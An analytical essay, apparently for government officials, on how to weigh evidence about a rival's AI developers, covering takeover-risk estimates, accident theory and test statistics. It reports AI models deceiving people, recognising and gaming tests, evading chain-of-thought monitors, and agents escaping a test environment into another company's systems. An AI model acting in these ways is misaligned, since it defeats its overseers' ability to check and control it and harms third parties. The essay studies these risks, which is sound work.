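Some evidence suggests that looking for problems helps. According to Leike, early versions of Claude Opus 4 deceived people at record rates, and Anthropic fixed most of this before release. While developing a later model, Opus 4.5, the company found that one set of training data was making the model much more aware that it was being tested. It removed the data, and the finished model was less aware of tests and better behaved. A developer that had not looked might have released a model that behaved well in tests partly because it recognised them. However, both accounts come from Anthropic itself. In both cases it was also able to fix the problem and continue, so they provide little evidence of what it would do if it found a problem it could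 not fix.

Karnofsky proposes that companies adopt a voluntary standard in advance. If a company's system seemed able to copy itself and survive without human help, the company could not release it, or build anything much larger, until it had given strong assurances. Outside experts would try to break the company's security, and the company would have to explain publicly why it believed the system was aligned. Karnofsky concedes that companies could get round the standard, for example by choosing a lenient auditor. He still expects it to change their behaviour, because a company that could not show its models were safe would face bad publicity and unhappy employees, and would have a reason to spend more on alignment.

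Karnofsky admits that it is hard to get a reliable signal from a company's leaders about whether they would keep to the standard when it mattered. Until a system is dangerous, they can always argue that they should move fast and raise money now so that they have the influence to do good later. A record of caution from a time when it required little sacrifice is therefore weak evidence that a developer will stop once its systems are dangerous.

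He also takes seriously the worry that standards will slow down cautious companies and let reckless ones overtake them. He answers that reckless companies may struggle to attract talented staff and customers. This answer is less convincing when the competitors are in different countries, since a government that wants its own developers to win can bring them customers and money.

### Spending a lead on safety

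A developer with a lead over its competitors can slow down without being overtaken immediately. Karnofsky thinks a careful company with a lead of several months could use its AI systems to do huge amounts of alignment research, or to produce convincing demonstrations of the danger if the research failed. Two months would allow thirty consecutive 48-hour runs of the kind Chen and colleagues carried out, and a large company could do many at once. The same period would allow far fewer experiments on failures that take days or weeks to appear.

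Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, has tried to put numbers on how much such efforts achieve. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, describes five situations, which differ in how much political will there is to reduce the risk and how much time that will buys:

- *Plan A:* strong international cooperation allows ten years of heavy investment in safety and slow, controlled progress in AI.
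- *Plan B:* the US government secures one to three years for safety work.
- *Plan C:* the leading company spends its own lead, of two to nine months, on the problem.
- *Plan D:* the company as a whole shows little interest, but a small team inside it does what it can with limited computing power.
- *Plan E:* hardly anyone makes a dedicated effort.

He puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. Transformer quotes him as saying that "risk is very elastic to how much people try".

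The difference of 68 percentage points depends on governments as well as careful engineers, since the "people" in Greenblatt's remark include heads of government. No company can give itself ten years by following good procedures, and even the one to three years of Plan B depend on Washington. A developer's own conduct matters most in the differences between Plans C, D and E. In Plan C its leaders are willing to use a lead for safety work, in Plan D they leave that work to a small team, and in Plan E nobody does it. Even Plan C needs some luck, because the company has to be ahead. A file on a rival's developers could help the official judge which of these three situations they are in, but it could not show that the world is in Plan A, which the official's own government would probably have to help bring about.

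Greenblatt concludes that people should work mainly on bringing about Plans C and D, which puts much of the responsibility on the leaders and staff of AI companies. But his percentages are one researcher's judgements. There are no past AI takeovers from which to calculate a rate, and another well-informed person could give very different numbers. The figures also don't isolate the effect of effort on risk. If governments agreed to ten years of caution, the warning signs might have been unusually clear, or alignment might have been going unusually well, and the risk might be lower for those reasons too.

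Greenblatt is also one of six named authors of AI 2040: Plan A, according to the *AI 2040 Plan A thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum. In this 2026 scenario, the United States and China agree to slow down. A comment from its authors in the Alignment Forum's discussion of *AI 2040 Plan A* attributes success in the scenario largely to having a "huge amount of time" with AI systems of roughly human ability, which many people can study for years.

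The scenario comes with an alignment roadmap for a less fortunate world, in which a responsible company leads by a year at most. The company's leaders are willing to make great sacrifices to prevent a takeover. Even so, the roadmap describes a takeover by misaligned AI as arguably the most likely outcome. The roadmap is a rough draft, and "most likely" is not a percentage, but the assessment matters because its writers have thought hard about how such a company should behave. Daniel Kokotajlo, another co-author, says in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026) that loss of control is more likely than not under current race conditions, because progress would be too fast and the systems' work too complex for people to understand.

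None of this contradicts the view that differences in practice matter. A responsible company might cut the risk a great deal and still leave it above one half. But the official has to tell ministers how much risk remains as well as how much the company's care has removed, because a minister who heard only about the improvement would badly misjudge the danger.

Careful developers who are ahead can use their lead to work on safety, which may make an accident less likely. But a government that fears what a rival state would do with superior AI will find that state's lead alarming. If it responds by urging its own developers to catch up, it reduces the time the leading developers have for safety.

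### Smaller disasters

Careful practice may also prevent accidents that fall far short of catastrophe. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. 80,000 Hours reports Kokotajlo's view that the incident combined abilities researchers had already seen separately, and that future systems with longer-term goals would fail far more ambitiously. Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests, and a company or government agency abroad could be in the same position next time.

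Someone who expects every developer to eventually lose control of superintelligence can still agree that better-isolated tests would prevent some break-ins before then. The official can therefore give a rival's developers credit for good containment whether or not the official expects that loss of control. Good containment should lower the estimate of ordinary harm, but it should lower the estimate of catastrophe only if there is a further reason to think the same precautions would hold a much more capable system. One incident cannot show how many fewer such accidents careful developers have.

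### What nuclear weapons and aircraft carriers can teach

Researchers studying industrial accidents debated whether good organisations can make dangerous technology safe decades before anyone asked this about AI. The sociologist Charles Perrow began developing his answer after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant. He argued that some technologies will have accidents however well people run them. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) explain in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that he identified these technologies by two features. A system is interactively complex if its parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot quickly understand. It is tightly coupled if a problem in one part spreads fast to the others. In a system with both features, small failures can combine and escalate before anyone understands them.

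Extra safety devices may even increase the risk, because each one is another part that can fail. In 1966 a piece of zirconium added to the Fermi reactor in Michigan as a safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and the core partly melted. Perrow concluded that people should not build such a system if an accident in it would be extremely serious. MIRI has reached much the same conclusion about superintelligence.

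Researchers in the high-reliability school were more hopeful. They studied organisations that did dangerous work with few disasters, including two aircraft carriers, American air traffic control and firefighting teams. They attributed the good record to leaders who valued safety as well as performance, a culture of reliability, learning from near misses, and plenty of backups. A developer could document most of these for a foreign government. If the researchers are right and their findings apply to AI, process evidence should be quite reassuring.

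Dulac and colleagues doubt that the findings apply even to the Space Shuttle. The organisations that the high-reliability researchers studied had what those researchers called "nearly full knowledge of the technical aspects of operations". They also had slack, since air traffic controllers keep aircraft far enough apart to correct a mistake in time, and a carrier in peacetime can cancel flights in bad weather. The Shuttle's engineers had neither advantage. They had known for two decades that foam broke off the fuel tank during launch but still did not fully understand why, and they were under pressure to keep to the schedule.

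But Dulac and colleagues also think Perrow was too pessimistic, because backups were the only safety measure he considered. Engineers can also simplify a system, make its parts less dependent on one another, replace a hazardous material with a harmless one, or limit the damage from an accident. Lifeboats, for example, can save people even though nobody can list every way a ship might sink.

Scott Sagan, a political scientist, tested both theories on American nuclear weapons. His book *The Limits of Safety* begins by contrasting the two, according to Purcell's review. Its cases include the Cuban missile crisis and the 1968 crash of an American bomber at Thule in Greenland. In a summary of his research, also called *Limits of safety* (1995), Sagan reported finding several near-accidents that had not been public before, and gave three reasons why the organisations in charge could not be perfectly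 safe. They were so complex that backup devices often shared a hidden weakness and could fail together. They were so tightly coupled that one failure quickly led to others. Their members also had their own interests to protect, which made it harder to learn from mistakes.

These close calls cannot settle whether Perrow is right, though they seem to support him. Someone who believes in good organisations can argue that none became an accident perhaps because the safeguards worked, while someone who agrees with Perrow can reply that the Americans were lucky. Sagan also expected states that were new to nuclear weapons to run even greater risks than the United States, so he thought the danger could differ between countries even with a technology that none could make perfectly safe.

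Sagan's point about backups applies well to AI. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 did the research, checked the code beforehand and reviewed suspected cheating afterwards. This was reasonable for an experiment on small models, but if Claude had a blind spot, it might have affected all three tasks. When a rival's file lists five layers of monitoring, the official should ask how many of them run on the same model.

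Observers can also look for the conditions that the high-reliability school considers favourable. Frontier developers do not have near-complete technical knowledge of their systems, and they replace them every few months, so in this respect they resemble the Shuttle's engineers more than a carrier's crew. They can do more to create slack, by giving a system fewer permissions, keeping it away from critical networks and leaving time between finding a problem and having to act on it. Competition makes all of this harder, much as war makes it harder for a carrier to cancel flights.

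The comparison fails in one important way. A warhead or a reactor can surprise the people who run it, but it does not behave better during an inspection, as some AI systems do during a test. A sufficiently capable misaligned system might also look for gaps between safeguards and exploit them. Perrow and the high-reliability school disagreed about accidents that nobody, and nothing, was trying to cause, so even if one side were entirely right, the official would still not know how well a good organisation would cope with a system that was working against it.

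## Working out how far the evidence should lower an estimate of risk

The unsolved-problem view and the practice-matters view are the same calculation with different inputs. They differ mainly in how hard alignment is assumed to be, and so in how much risk careful developers are expected to avoid. By writing out the calculation, an official can see how far evidence about a rival's developers should lower the estimate of risk under either view, or one in between.

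Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) divides the possible difficulty into three levels:

- *Easy:* the techniques developers already have are largely sufficient, and there is very little chance of a catastrophe from safety failures.
- *Middle:* catastrophe is a real possibility, and avoiding it takes a substantial scientific and engineering effort, but the effort can succeed.
- *Hard:* nobody can control a system far more capable than people, so nobody should build one.

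Anthropic calls these the optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios. Olah's scale covers much the same range in finer steps. Anthropic did not say which scenario it thought most likely, but it expected its own research to do the most good in the intermediate one.

### How care and difficulty combine

Suppose for now that the official knows how hard alignment is and wonders only whether the rival's developers are careful. Let p be the probability that they are, C the risk of catastrophe if they are careful, and K the risk if they are careless. The official's estimate is an average of the two risks:

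estimate = p × C + (1 − p) × K

Now suppose the file raises p to p′ and the official learns nothing else from it. The new estimate is p′ × C + (1 − p′) × K. Subtracting it from the old one gives

fall in the estimate = (p′ − p) × (K − C)

The estimate therefore falls by the rise in the probability that the developers are careful (p′ − p), multiplied by the difference between the risk if they are careless and the risk if they are careful (K − C). The first number is close to zero if outsiders cannot tell careful developers from careless ones, and the second is close to zero if care makes no difference to the risk.

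In practice the official doesn't know how hard alignment is, so they average K − C across the levels of difficulty, weighting each level by the probability that alignment is that hard. This assumes that careful developers are equally common at every level.

### An illustrative example

The numbers below are invented to show how the rule works. Suppose the file raises the official's probability that the developers are careful from 50% to 80%. The last two columns give the official's estimate of risk before and after reading the file, if the level of difficulty were known.

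| Level | Risk if careful | Risk if careless | Estimate before | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1% | 5% | 3% | 1.8% |
| Middle | 15% | 60% | 37.5% | 24% |
| Hard | 90% | 95% | 92.5% | 91% |

The file lowers the estimate by 13.5 percentage points at the middle level and by less than two at the others.

Three officials who read the same file, and believe it equally, can then reach very different conclusions:

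| Official | Weights (easy/middle/hard) | Estimate before | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided | 20/40/40 | 52.6% | 46.4% |
| Close to the unsolved-problem view | 2/8/90 | 86.3% | 83.9% |
| Close to the practice-matters view | 30/65/5 | 29.9% | 20.7% |

The third official's estimate falls by almost a third of its former value, and the second's by about 3%. The undecided official's estimate would still be 42.2% even with proof that the developers were careful, because most of the remaining risk comes from the chance that alignment is hard.

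Raising the probability from 50% to 80% takes strong evidence. The official has to think careful developers are four times as likely as careless ones to produce such a file. If they are only twice as likely, the probability rises to 67%, and the undecided official's estimate falls by about 3.5 points instead of 6.2.

Evidence that could reassure the official must also be able to alarm them. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe someone who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 25% and is waiting for the answer to a question. The answer has a 20% chance of lowering the estimate to 6.2% and an 80% chance of raising it to 29.7%. Weighted by their chances, the two estimates still average 25%. Similarly, if the undecided official had thought a good file and a bad one equally likely, a bad one should lower the probability of care to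 20% and raise the estimate of risk to 58.8%. Sending nothing should usually count a little against a rival, although it may have other reasons for secrecy.

Some of the invented numbers matter much more than others. *Careful* in the table means taking precautions while continuing to build. Suppose that, at the hard level, careful developers would also realize half the time that they had no working method and would then stop. Their risk would be 45% instead of 90%. The same rise in the probability of care would then lower the second official's estimate by almost 15 points, which is more than either of the other officials' estimates would fall. But the file would have to provide evidence that careful developers would stop.

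The easy level matters less, although *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* argues that carelessness could be fatal even there. Its example is Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot, who built a steam-powered vehicle in 1769 without brakes, which earlier steam pumps had not needed, and allegedly crashed it into a wall. A developer that left out the equivalent of brakes on a superintelligence might not get a second attempt. A commenter replied that Olah's steam-engine level seems to assume that today's methods will carry over, in which case the story describes a harder problem. If the original argument is right, and the risk from careless developers at the easy level is 30% rather than 5%, the undecided official's estimate would fall by 7.7 points instead of 6.2.

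### More than one developer

Ministers want to know the chance of a catastrophe caused by anyone, including their own country's developers. Suppose that two developers are building very capable systems, that alignment is at the middle level, and that whether one fails has no effect on whether the other does. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then:

- 1 − 0.85², or 27.8%, if both are careful;
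- 1 − 0.85 × 0.40, or 66%, if one is careful and the other careless;
- 1 − 0.40², or 84%, if both are careless.

If an official's own country had a careless developer, the official would still face a 66% risk after learning for certain that the rival's developer was careful. At the hard level, where each careful developer carries a 90% risk, the combined risk from two careful developers is again 99%.

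One developer's care makes a difference only if the other developers avoid catastrophe, so its value depends on them. At the middle level, a careless developer that becomes careful lowers the overall risk by 38 percentage points if the only other developer is careful, and by 18 if the other is careless. With three careless others, the reduction is less than 3 points.

Economists have found the same pattern elsewhere. Brookings' *Interdependent Security* notes that an airline that invests in screening remains vulnerable unless other airlines do the same. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2003) shows that the incentive to invest in protection can approach zero as the number of unprotected parties grows. When the parties are alike, there are often two stable outcomes, one in which everyone invests and one in which nobody does. *You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) extends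 the analysis to events that can happen only once, such as the worst AI catastrophes. Proof of a rival's care should therefore lower the official's estimate of risk most when developers at home are careful too.

The calculation treats failures as independent only within a given level of difficulty, because if alignment is hard for one developer it is hard for all of them. Software engineers met a similar problem when they asked separate teams to write versions of the same program as backups for one another. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* cites a 1985 result by Eckhardt and Lee that such versions fail together more often than independent ones would. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* explains that this happens because some tasks are harder than others, so several versions tend to fail on the same ones.

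With the undecided official's weights, a careful developer carries a 42.2% risk of catastrophe. Treating two such developers as fully independent gives a 66.6% chance of at least one catastrophe, which is too high because both face the same underlying difficulty. Calculating the chance at each level of difficulty and then averaging gives 51.1%. Shared difficulty lowers the chance of at least one failure, but it makes backups less reliable because if one careful developer fails, the others probably will too.

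Even within a level, it is doubtful that developers fail independently. If two careful developers used the same methods and always succeeded or failed together, their combined risk at the middle level would be 15%, the same as for one of them.

### Evidence about the difficulty itself

Evidence can also change the weights on the three levels, and this may move the estimate much further than evidence about a developer's habits. Transformer reports that in January 2026 David Dalrymple cut his estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8%, after finding current models better aligned than he had expected. In the illustrative example, by contrast, evidence about one developer's practice could lower the undecided official's estimate by at most 10.4 percentage points.

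An official can get such evidence from developers at home rather than from the rival. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike reports that OpenAI's and Google's models became more aligned at around the same time as Anthropic's in 2025. The most likely explanation for three competitors improving together is that present models are not very hard to align.

Good results should shift the weights only if they would be less likely at some levels than at others. In 2023 Anthropic warned that, until developers build very powerful systems, the worst situations may look like the best. Suppose the undecided official learns that the rival's models did well in alignment tests, but still thinks the developers are as likely to be careless as careful. Two sets of invented numbers show why the warning matters:

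- *Hard problems show early.* The chance of such good results is 90% at the easy level, 60% at the middle level and 20% at the hard level. The weights move from 20/40/40 to 36/48/16, and the estimate falls from 52.6% to 33.9%.
- *Hard problems stay hidden.* The chance is 90% at the easy level, 60% at the middle level and 90% at the hard level. The weights move to about 23/31/46, and the estimate rises to 54.9%.

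The second result is surprising, but it follows from the assumptions. If trouble at the middle level usually appears while systems are still weak, seeing none makes that level less likely, and much of its probability shifts to the hard level.

Researchers disagree about which case is closer to the truth. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger argues that developers have so far met only the easy versions of the problems he worries about. Models that behaved badly did so openly, often writing out their bad reasoning, and people could check what they had done. We would expect developers to handle problems like these at almost any level of alignment difficulty, so their success should hardly change the weight given to each level.

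Garriga-Alonso replied in the discussion of Hubinger's essay that some of the pessimists' predictions had failed. They had expected capable AI to pursue its goals ruthlessly, but he said today's models look more like people. He also expects each well-aligned model to help developers supervise a slightly more capable successor. Hubinger answered that a misaligned model could sabotage this work and make its successor loyal to itself. He also thought the gap in capability between one model and the next was growing. Another commenter, who had worked on the research group Epoch's index of AI capabilities, disputed this, saying the index showed a steady rise.

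Garriga-Alonso is right that a failed prediction has to count as evidence. The official should therefore give good results some weight, but less than in the first case above, because nobody has yet tested the methods on systems that people cannot check.

Leike gives a different reason for putting less weight on the hard level. He argues that developers don't have to align a superintelligence directly. They need only build a system that matches people at alignment research and can be trusted to do it, and he says people will still be able to understand that system's work. If he is right, alignment could be at the middle level even though superintelligence is far beyond human understanding. His argument holds only if an alignment method exists and there is enough time to find it.

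### What the answer depends on

The weights and the risks are judgements. *How hard a problem is alignment* tries to improve on judgement by comparing the labour that different problems required. It estimates that making steam engines safe took 15,000–30,000 person-years, that the rocketry leading to the Apollo landings took about 3.5 million, and that AI safety has taken 3,600–27,000 so far. The author guesses that the work on AI safety is 10–20% complete, which would make alignment harder than steam-engine safety but probably easier than Apollo. AI chatbots produced most of these totals, and they disagreed widely about the one for AI safety. The comparison is a sensible way to think about the question, but an official can't use it to decide whether to give the hard level a weight of 40% or 90%.

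A single percentage also doesn't show how much of an estimate reflects ignorance. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) suggests dividing an expert's view into certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. An estimate of 25% could mean 25% certainty that it will happen and 75% certainty that it won't, or 0.1% certainty that it will, 0.3% certainty that it won't, and 99.6% ignorance. Lohn recommends that policymakers also ask how strong the evidence is both for and against a catastrophe. An official who told ministers only that the risk had fallen to 46.4% would conceal that other reasonable weights give 20.7% or 83.9%.

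The rule also assumes that the capability of the developers' systems does not change. Anthropic judged Claude Mythos Preview, announced in 2026, to be the best-aligned model it had released, but also much more capable and more autonomous than any before it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* quotes the company's comparison of the model to a careful, experienced mountain guide, who may put clients in greater danger than a careless novice would. Suppose that at the middle level a more capable system raises the risk from 15% to 30% for careful developers and from 60% to 75% for careless ones. The official's estimate would then rise from 37.5% to 39%, even though the probability that the developers are careful had risen from 50% to 80%. An official should therefore check whether a new file describes the same generation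 of systems as the last one.

Two governments may also start from different weights and keep them. Rosenberg and colleagues brought together 22 forecasters and specialists who disagreed about AI risk. After eight weeks of reading and discussion, the median estimate of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20% in the worried group and 0.12% in the sceptical one, although each group could summarise the other's arguments well. One of the best questions for narrowing the gap was whether evaluators would find by 2030 that AI systems had dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown, but the answer was expected to close only about 5% of it.

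Two governments that start from different probabilities could exchange honest files for years and remain far apart. Robert Aumann's theorem rules out lasting disagreement between perfectly rational people who start from the same probabilities and know each other's conclusions, but *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* notes that the assumption of a shared starting point is doubtful in practice. A sending state that thinks like the third official will expect its file to lower the estimate by about 9 points, but if the receiving state thinks like the second, the estimate will fall by less than 3, without either side acting in bad faith. The two states may still agree on what to do. One sceptic in the study said that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same policy as a 25% chance.

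When the stakes are this large, even a small fall in the estimated risk can matter, depending on what caused it. Evidence that lowers the official's estimate does not by itself make the developers any less dangerous, so the fall is useful only if it changes a decision. A government that would take drastic steps at any risk above 5% would take them at both 86.3% and 83.9%. But if careless developers become careful, perhaps because a foreign government keeps asking for evidence, the danger itself falls. On the second official's weights, it falls by about 8 percentage points if they are the only developers. If the catastrophe would kill everyone alive, that is equivalent to saving more than 600 million lives on average.

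## Evidence to ask for if practice makes the difference

If careful developers run a much lower risk than careless ones, the official needs evidence that distinguishes them. An item in the file does this only if a careless developer would have had trouble producing it. To raise the official's confidence that a developer is careful from 50% to 80%, a careful developer must be four times as likely as a careless one to produce the evidence. A well-written safety report that any company could publish falls far short of that ratio.

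Weak pieces of evidence can add up if they are independent. Suppose a file holds three, each twice as likely to come from a careful developer as from a careless one. If they are independent, the odds that the developer is careful rise from 1:1 to 8:1, a probability of 89%. If the same compliance office wrote all three, the last two may add almost nothing, and the probability stays near 67%. Two pages from people with different employers may therefore be worth more than a long file from a single office.

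Process evidence supports the claim that a system is safe only if we assume that people who work in this way build safe things. For aircraft, this assumption has support because manufacturers have followed similar procedures for decades and anyone can count the crashes. Nobody has such a record for AI systems far more capable than today's. Outcome evidence avoids the assumption because it concerns the system itself, but it needs process evidence to be credible. A test score means little unless the official knows that the developers tested the model they went on to use, counted the failed runs and kept the questions out of the training data. Ibrahim Habli and Tim Kelly, safety engineers at the University of York, have similarly argued that the case for safety-critical software should rest on evidence about the product, with process evidence to show why the product evidence can be trusted.

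### Published policies

The easiest evidence to get is a frontier safety policy, in which a company sets out the dangers it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that they include conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards prove insufficient. They also provide for tests during training, before release and after release.

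A policy shows that somebody at the company has thought about when to stop, and it gives outsiders a standard to hold the company to. But a policy is easy to write, and a careless company could copy a competitor's. Companies also write exceptions into their policies. When OpenAI revised its policy in April 2025, it reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable protection, as long as overall risk did not rise, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Management would make the final decisions. A Chinese official reading that clause would have to consider that a reckless release by a Chinese company could lead OpenAI to loosen its rules.

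A policy can also leave out the activity that matters most. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, covers models deployed externally. It covers internal use only in some cases, where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight. But a model can escape before release, as OpenAI's agents did in July. An official who fears loss of control should ask which document covers training and internal testing.

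OpenAI wrote the framework to explain how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union. Legal duties make a policy somewhat stronger, because someone may be able to go to court over a breach. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the state's attorney general spoke of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has yet ruled on these allegations. A foreign government has no part in such a case, but it can read whatever the case makes public.

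Companies revise their policies, so the official should keep dated copies and ask for a reason whenever a new version is weaker than the last. If a developer can't explain why it dropped a condition for stopping, that is useful evidence about its safety practice.

### Records that people followed the policy

The official should next ask for records of what the developers did, such as minutes of release decisions, logs of the systems' actions and incident reports. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in late September 2026, is a good guide to what to ask for. It recommended storing transcripts of the company's agents' activity on write-once systems, so that neither an agent nor an employee could alter them later, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, a post by the commentator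 Zvi Mowshowitz, lists the organisational measures, which include written dissents before a training run, approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist, audits, investigations of incidents and public disclosure afterwards.

A foreign government could check whether records had been edited later without reading them. The developer would compute a hash of each record, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file, and send it to the government the day the record is made. If the developer opens the file to inspection two years later, the government can compute the hash again to check that the file is the original. This takes almost no effort and gives away no secrets. It would not expose records that were false from the start or events that nobody wrote down.

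The most persuasive records are ones that a careless developer would have had no reason to create. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) mentions that the company held back a model, GPT‑6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. The official would learn more from the test results, objections and minutes behind that decision than from a hundred signed approvals, because careful and careless developers both produce approvals.

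A record with no reported breaches should worry the official. *OpenAI Just Admitted a Safety Process Went Wrong During Training*, a second-hand summary on a community website, describes OpenAI's May 2026 disclosure that it had broken one of its own rules by accidentally rewarding models for the content of their chain of thought in some training runs. OpenAI asked three outside groups to review the breach. If a careful developer accidentally breaks a rule in 2% of its training runs, the chance of no breach in 200 runs is 0.98²⁰⁰, or less than 2%. A developer that reports no breaches over that many runs has therefore either done extraordinarily well or not looked hard.

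Employees are often the people who reveal that safety records don't reflect a company's actual practice. David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI published with its major launches, resigned in protest in 2026. According to thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he said that the companies building AI "aren't being nearly careful enough". His resignation does not show that any particular report was false. But officials keep this kind of report on file, and the person best placed to know the practice behind these reports did not find it reassuring.

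The absence of such a protest means little if people are afraid to speak. OpenAI fired three safety researchers in the autumn of 2026, ostensibly for improperly sharing information during an outside collaboration on safety. Whether or not the firings were justified, their colleagues may now hesitate to talk to outsiders. The official should ask what protection a developer's staff have, especially in a country where criticising a national champion could lead to worse than dismissal.

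### How many trials a test needs

Test results allow a calculation. Suppose a system fails in a fraction *f* of its tasks and the trials are independent of one another. The chance that *n* trials show no failure is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. For large *n* this chance falls to 5% when *f* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is roughly −3. After *n* trials without a failure, the official can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*:

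- 300 clean trials give a bound of 1 in 100.
- 30,000 give a bound of 1 in 10,000.
- 300,000 give a bound of 1 in 100,000.

One failure in the 300,000 trials would raise the bound to about 1.6 in 100,000. To bring the bound back down, the developer would need about 474,000 trials in total, with no further failures.

Whether 1 in 100,000 is good enough depends on how much work the system does and how bad a failure would be. A system that carries out a million tasks a day could fail ten times a day and stay within the bound. That would be tolerable if a failure meant a wrong answer about train times, but not if it meant a break-in at another company.

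Trials of long tasks need a lot of running time. If each task takes eight hours, 300,000 of them take 2.4 million hours, or 100 days with a thousand copies of the system running at once. By then the developer may have trained a successor, and the trials would have to start again. Engineers faced the same problem with software that flies aircraft. In 1993, two pairs of researchers (Butler and Finelli, and Littlewood and Strigini) argued that nobody could test such software for long enough to demonstrate the extremely low failure rates it needs.

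The bound also depends on how many failures are caught by the people or programs that grade the trials. If the graders catch only half, a clean result from *n* trials gives a bound of about 6/*n*, twice what it would be if they caught every failure. The official therefore needs the developer to report how often the graders catch failures, as well as the number of trials.

All these bounds apply to real use only if the trials resemble it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving a small number of employees access to a model trained to work on long tasks. The model then failed in ways that the tests before deployment had not captured. Running those tests ten times as often would have tightened only the bound on the failure rate under test conditions. OpenAI suspended access, built new tests from the failures and restored limited access.

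Test results are especially useful to a foreign government because it can sometimes repeat the tests itself. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models and published the results, as OpenAI reported that August. If two competing companies can do this, so could two states. US officials can already download a Chinese open-weight model and test it for months without asking anyone. But this works only for models that developers have released, and a country's most dangerous model may not be one of them.

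### When the system recognises the test

The 3/*n* rule assumes that a system fails at the same rate whether or not anyone is testing it. This is false for AI models that behave better when they notice a test, and signs that models notice tests have become more common.

Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model it released in 2025, gave signs of noticing something unnatural in about 13% of automated test scenarios, according to LiFO's *«Νομίζω ότι με δοκιμάζετε»*. In September 2025 Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported with OpenAI that awareness of being tested had risen from 2% to 20.6% in one experimental run. A year later OpenAI said that the reasoning of GPT‑6 Astra had become harder to monitor. OpenAI's newer report on GPT‑6.2 Astra, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, describes more signs of test awareness than in GPT‑6 Astra and a greater ability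 in some tests to evade monitors that read the chain of thought. These figures come from different tests, so they can't be combined into a single trend. They are fairly believable, though, since a company gains little by announcing that its model has become harder to check.

How much this weakens the bound depends on which tests the model recognises. Suppose it recognises 20.6% of them at random and always behaves well in those. Then only 238,200 of 300,000 clean trials are informative, and the bound rises from 1 in 100,000 to about 1.26 in 100,000, which an official could accept. But recognition is unlikely to be random. A request to summarise a report looks the same in a test as in an office, whereas a scene in which the model finds an unguarded password an hour before its own shutdown looks like something a researcher made up. If the model recognises every scenario of the dangerous kind,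 trials of that kind provide no information, however many are run.

Researchers also count test awareness only when a model shows it, for example by writing that it may be in a test. They may miss cases where a model notices the test but does not mention it. A fall in the reported rate could therefore mean that the tests have become more realistic, or that the model has stopped mentioning that it may be in a test.

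According to OpenAI's report, GPT‑6.2 Astra did about as well as its predecessor on most alignment tests. Mowshowitz thinks this means OpenAI is losing ground, because the new model is better at recognising the tests and still scored about the same. The scores are at least compatible with that, but an official who saw only them would conclude that nothing had changed.

The best check is to compare failure rates in tests and in ordinary use. If 30,000 trials without a failure suggest a rate below 1 in 10,000, but monitors find 20 failures in 20,000 real tasks, or 1 in 1,000, the trials did not resemble real use. The official should ask for both rates and for the share of tests that the system seemed to recognise as tests. OpenAI's September proposals already include tracking that share and setting levels that would block further progress.

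Such a comparison still relies on working monitors, and OpenAI doubts that they will keep working unaided. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers show they have adequate safeguards before their systems pass agreed capability limits. The first limit would concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). They would set the limits partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. OpenAI published its own models' figures to encourage others to do the same. But InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the figures come from the company's internal code and that outsiders cannot verify them. Pachocki also concedes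 that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories. A foreign government could use perplexity to follow one company's progress over time if it trusted the company's figures.

### Outsiders who can look inside

An evaluator inside the company can examine unreleased models and ask questions the developer did not think to answer. In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators roughly the same access as employees, and Altman promised the same at OpenAI. The two companies have since kept their promises to very different degrees.

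Anthropic announced in October that six people from METR had company computers, office space and access to internal systems similar to that of its own risk assessors. They have no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of Anthropic's models. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR may publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted material. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports these terms. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom, and those with the lowest level of access need its approval to publish.

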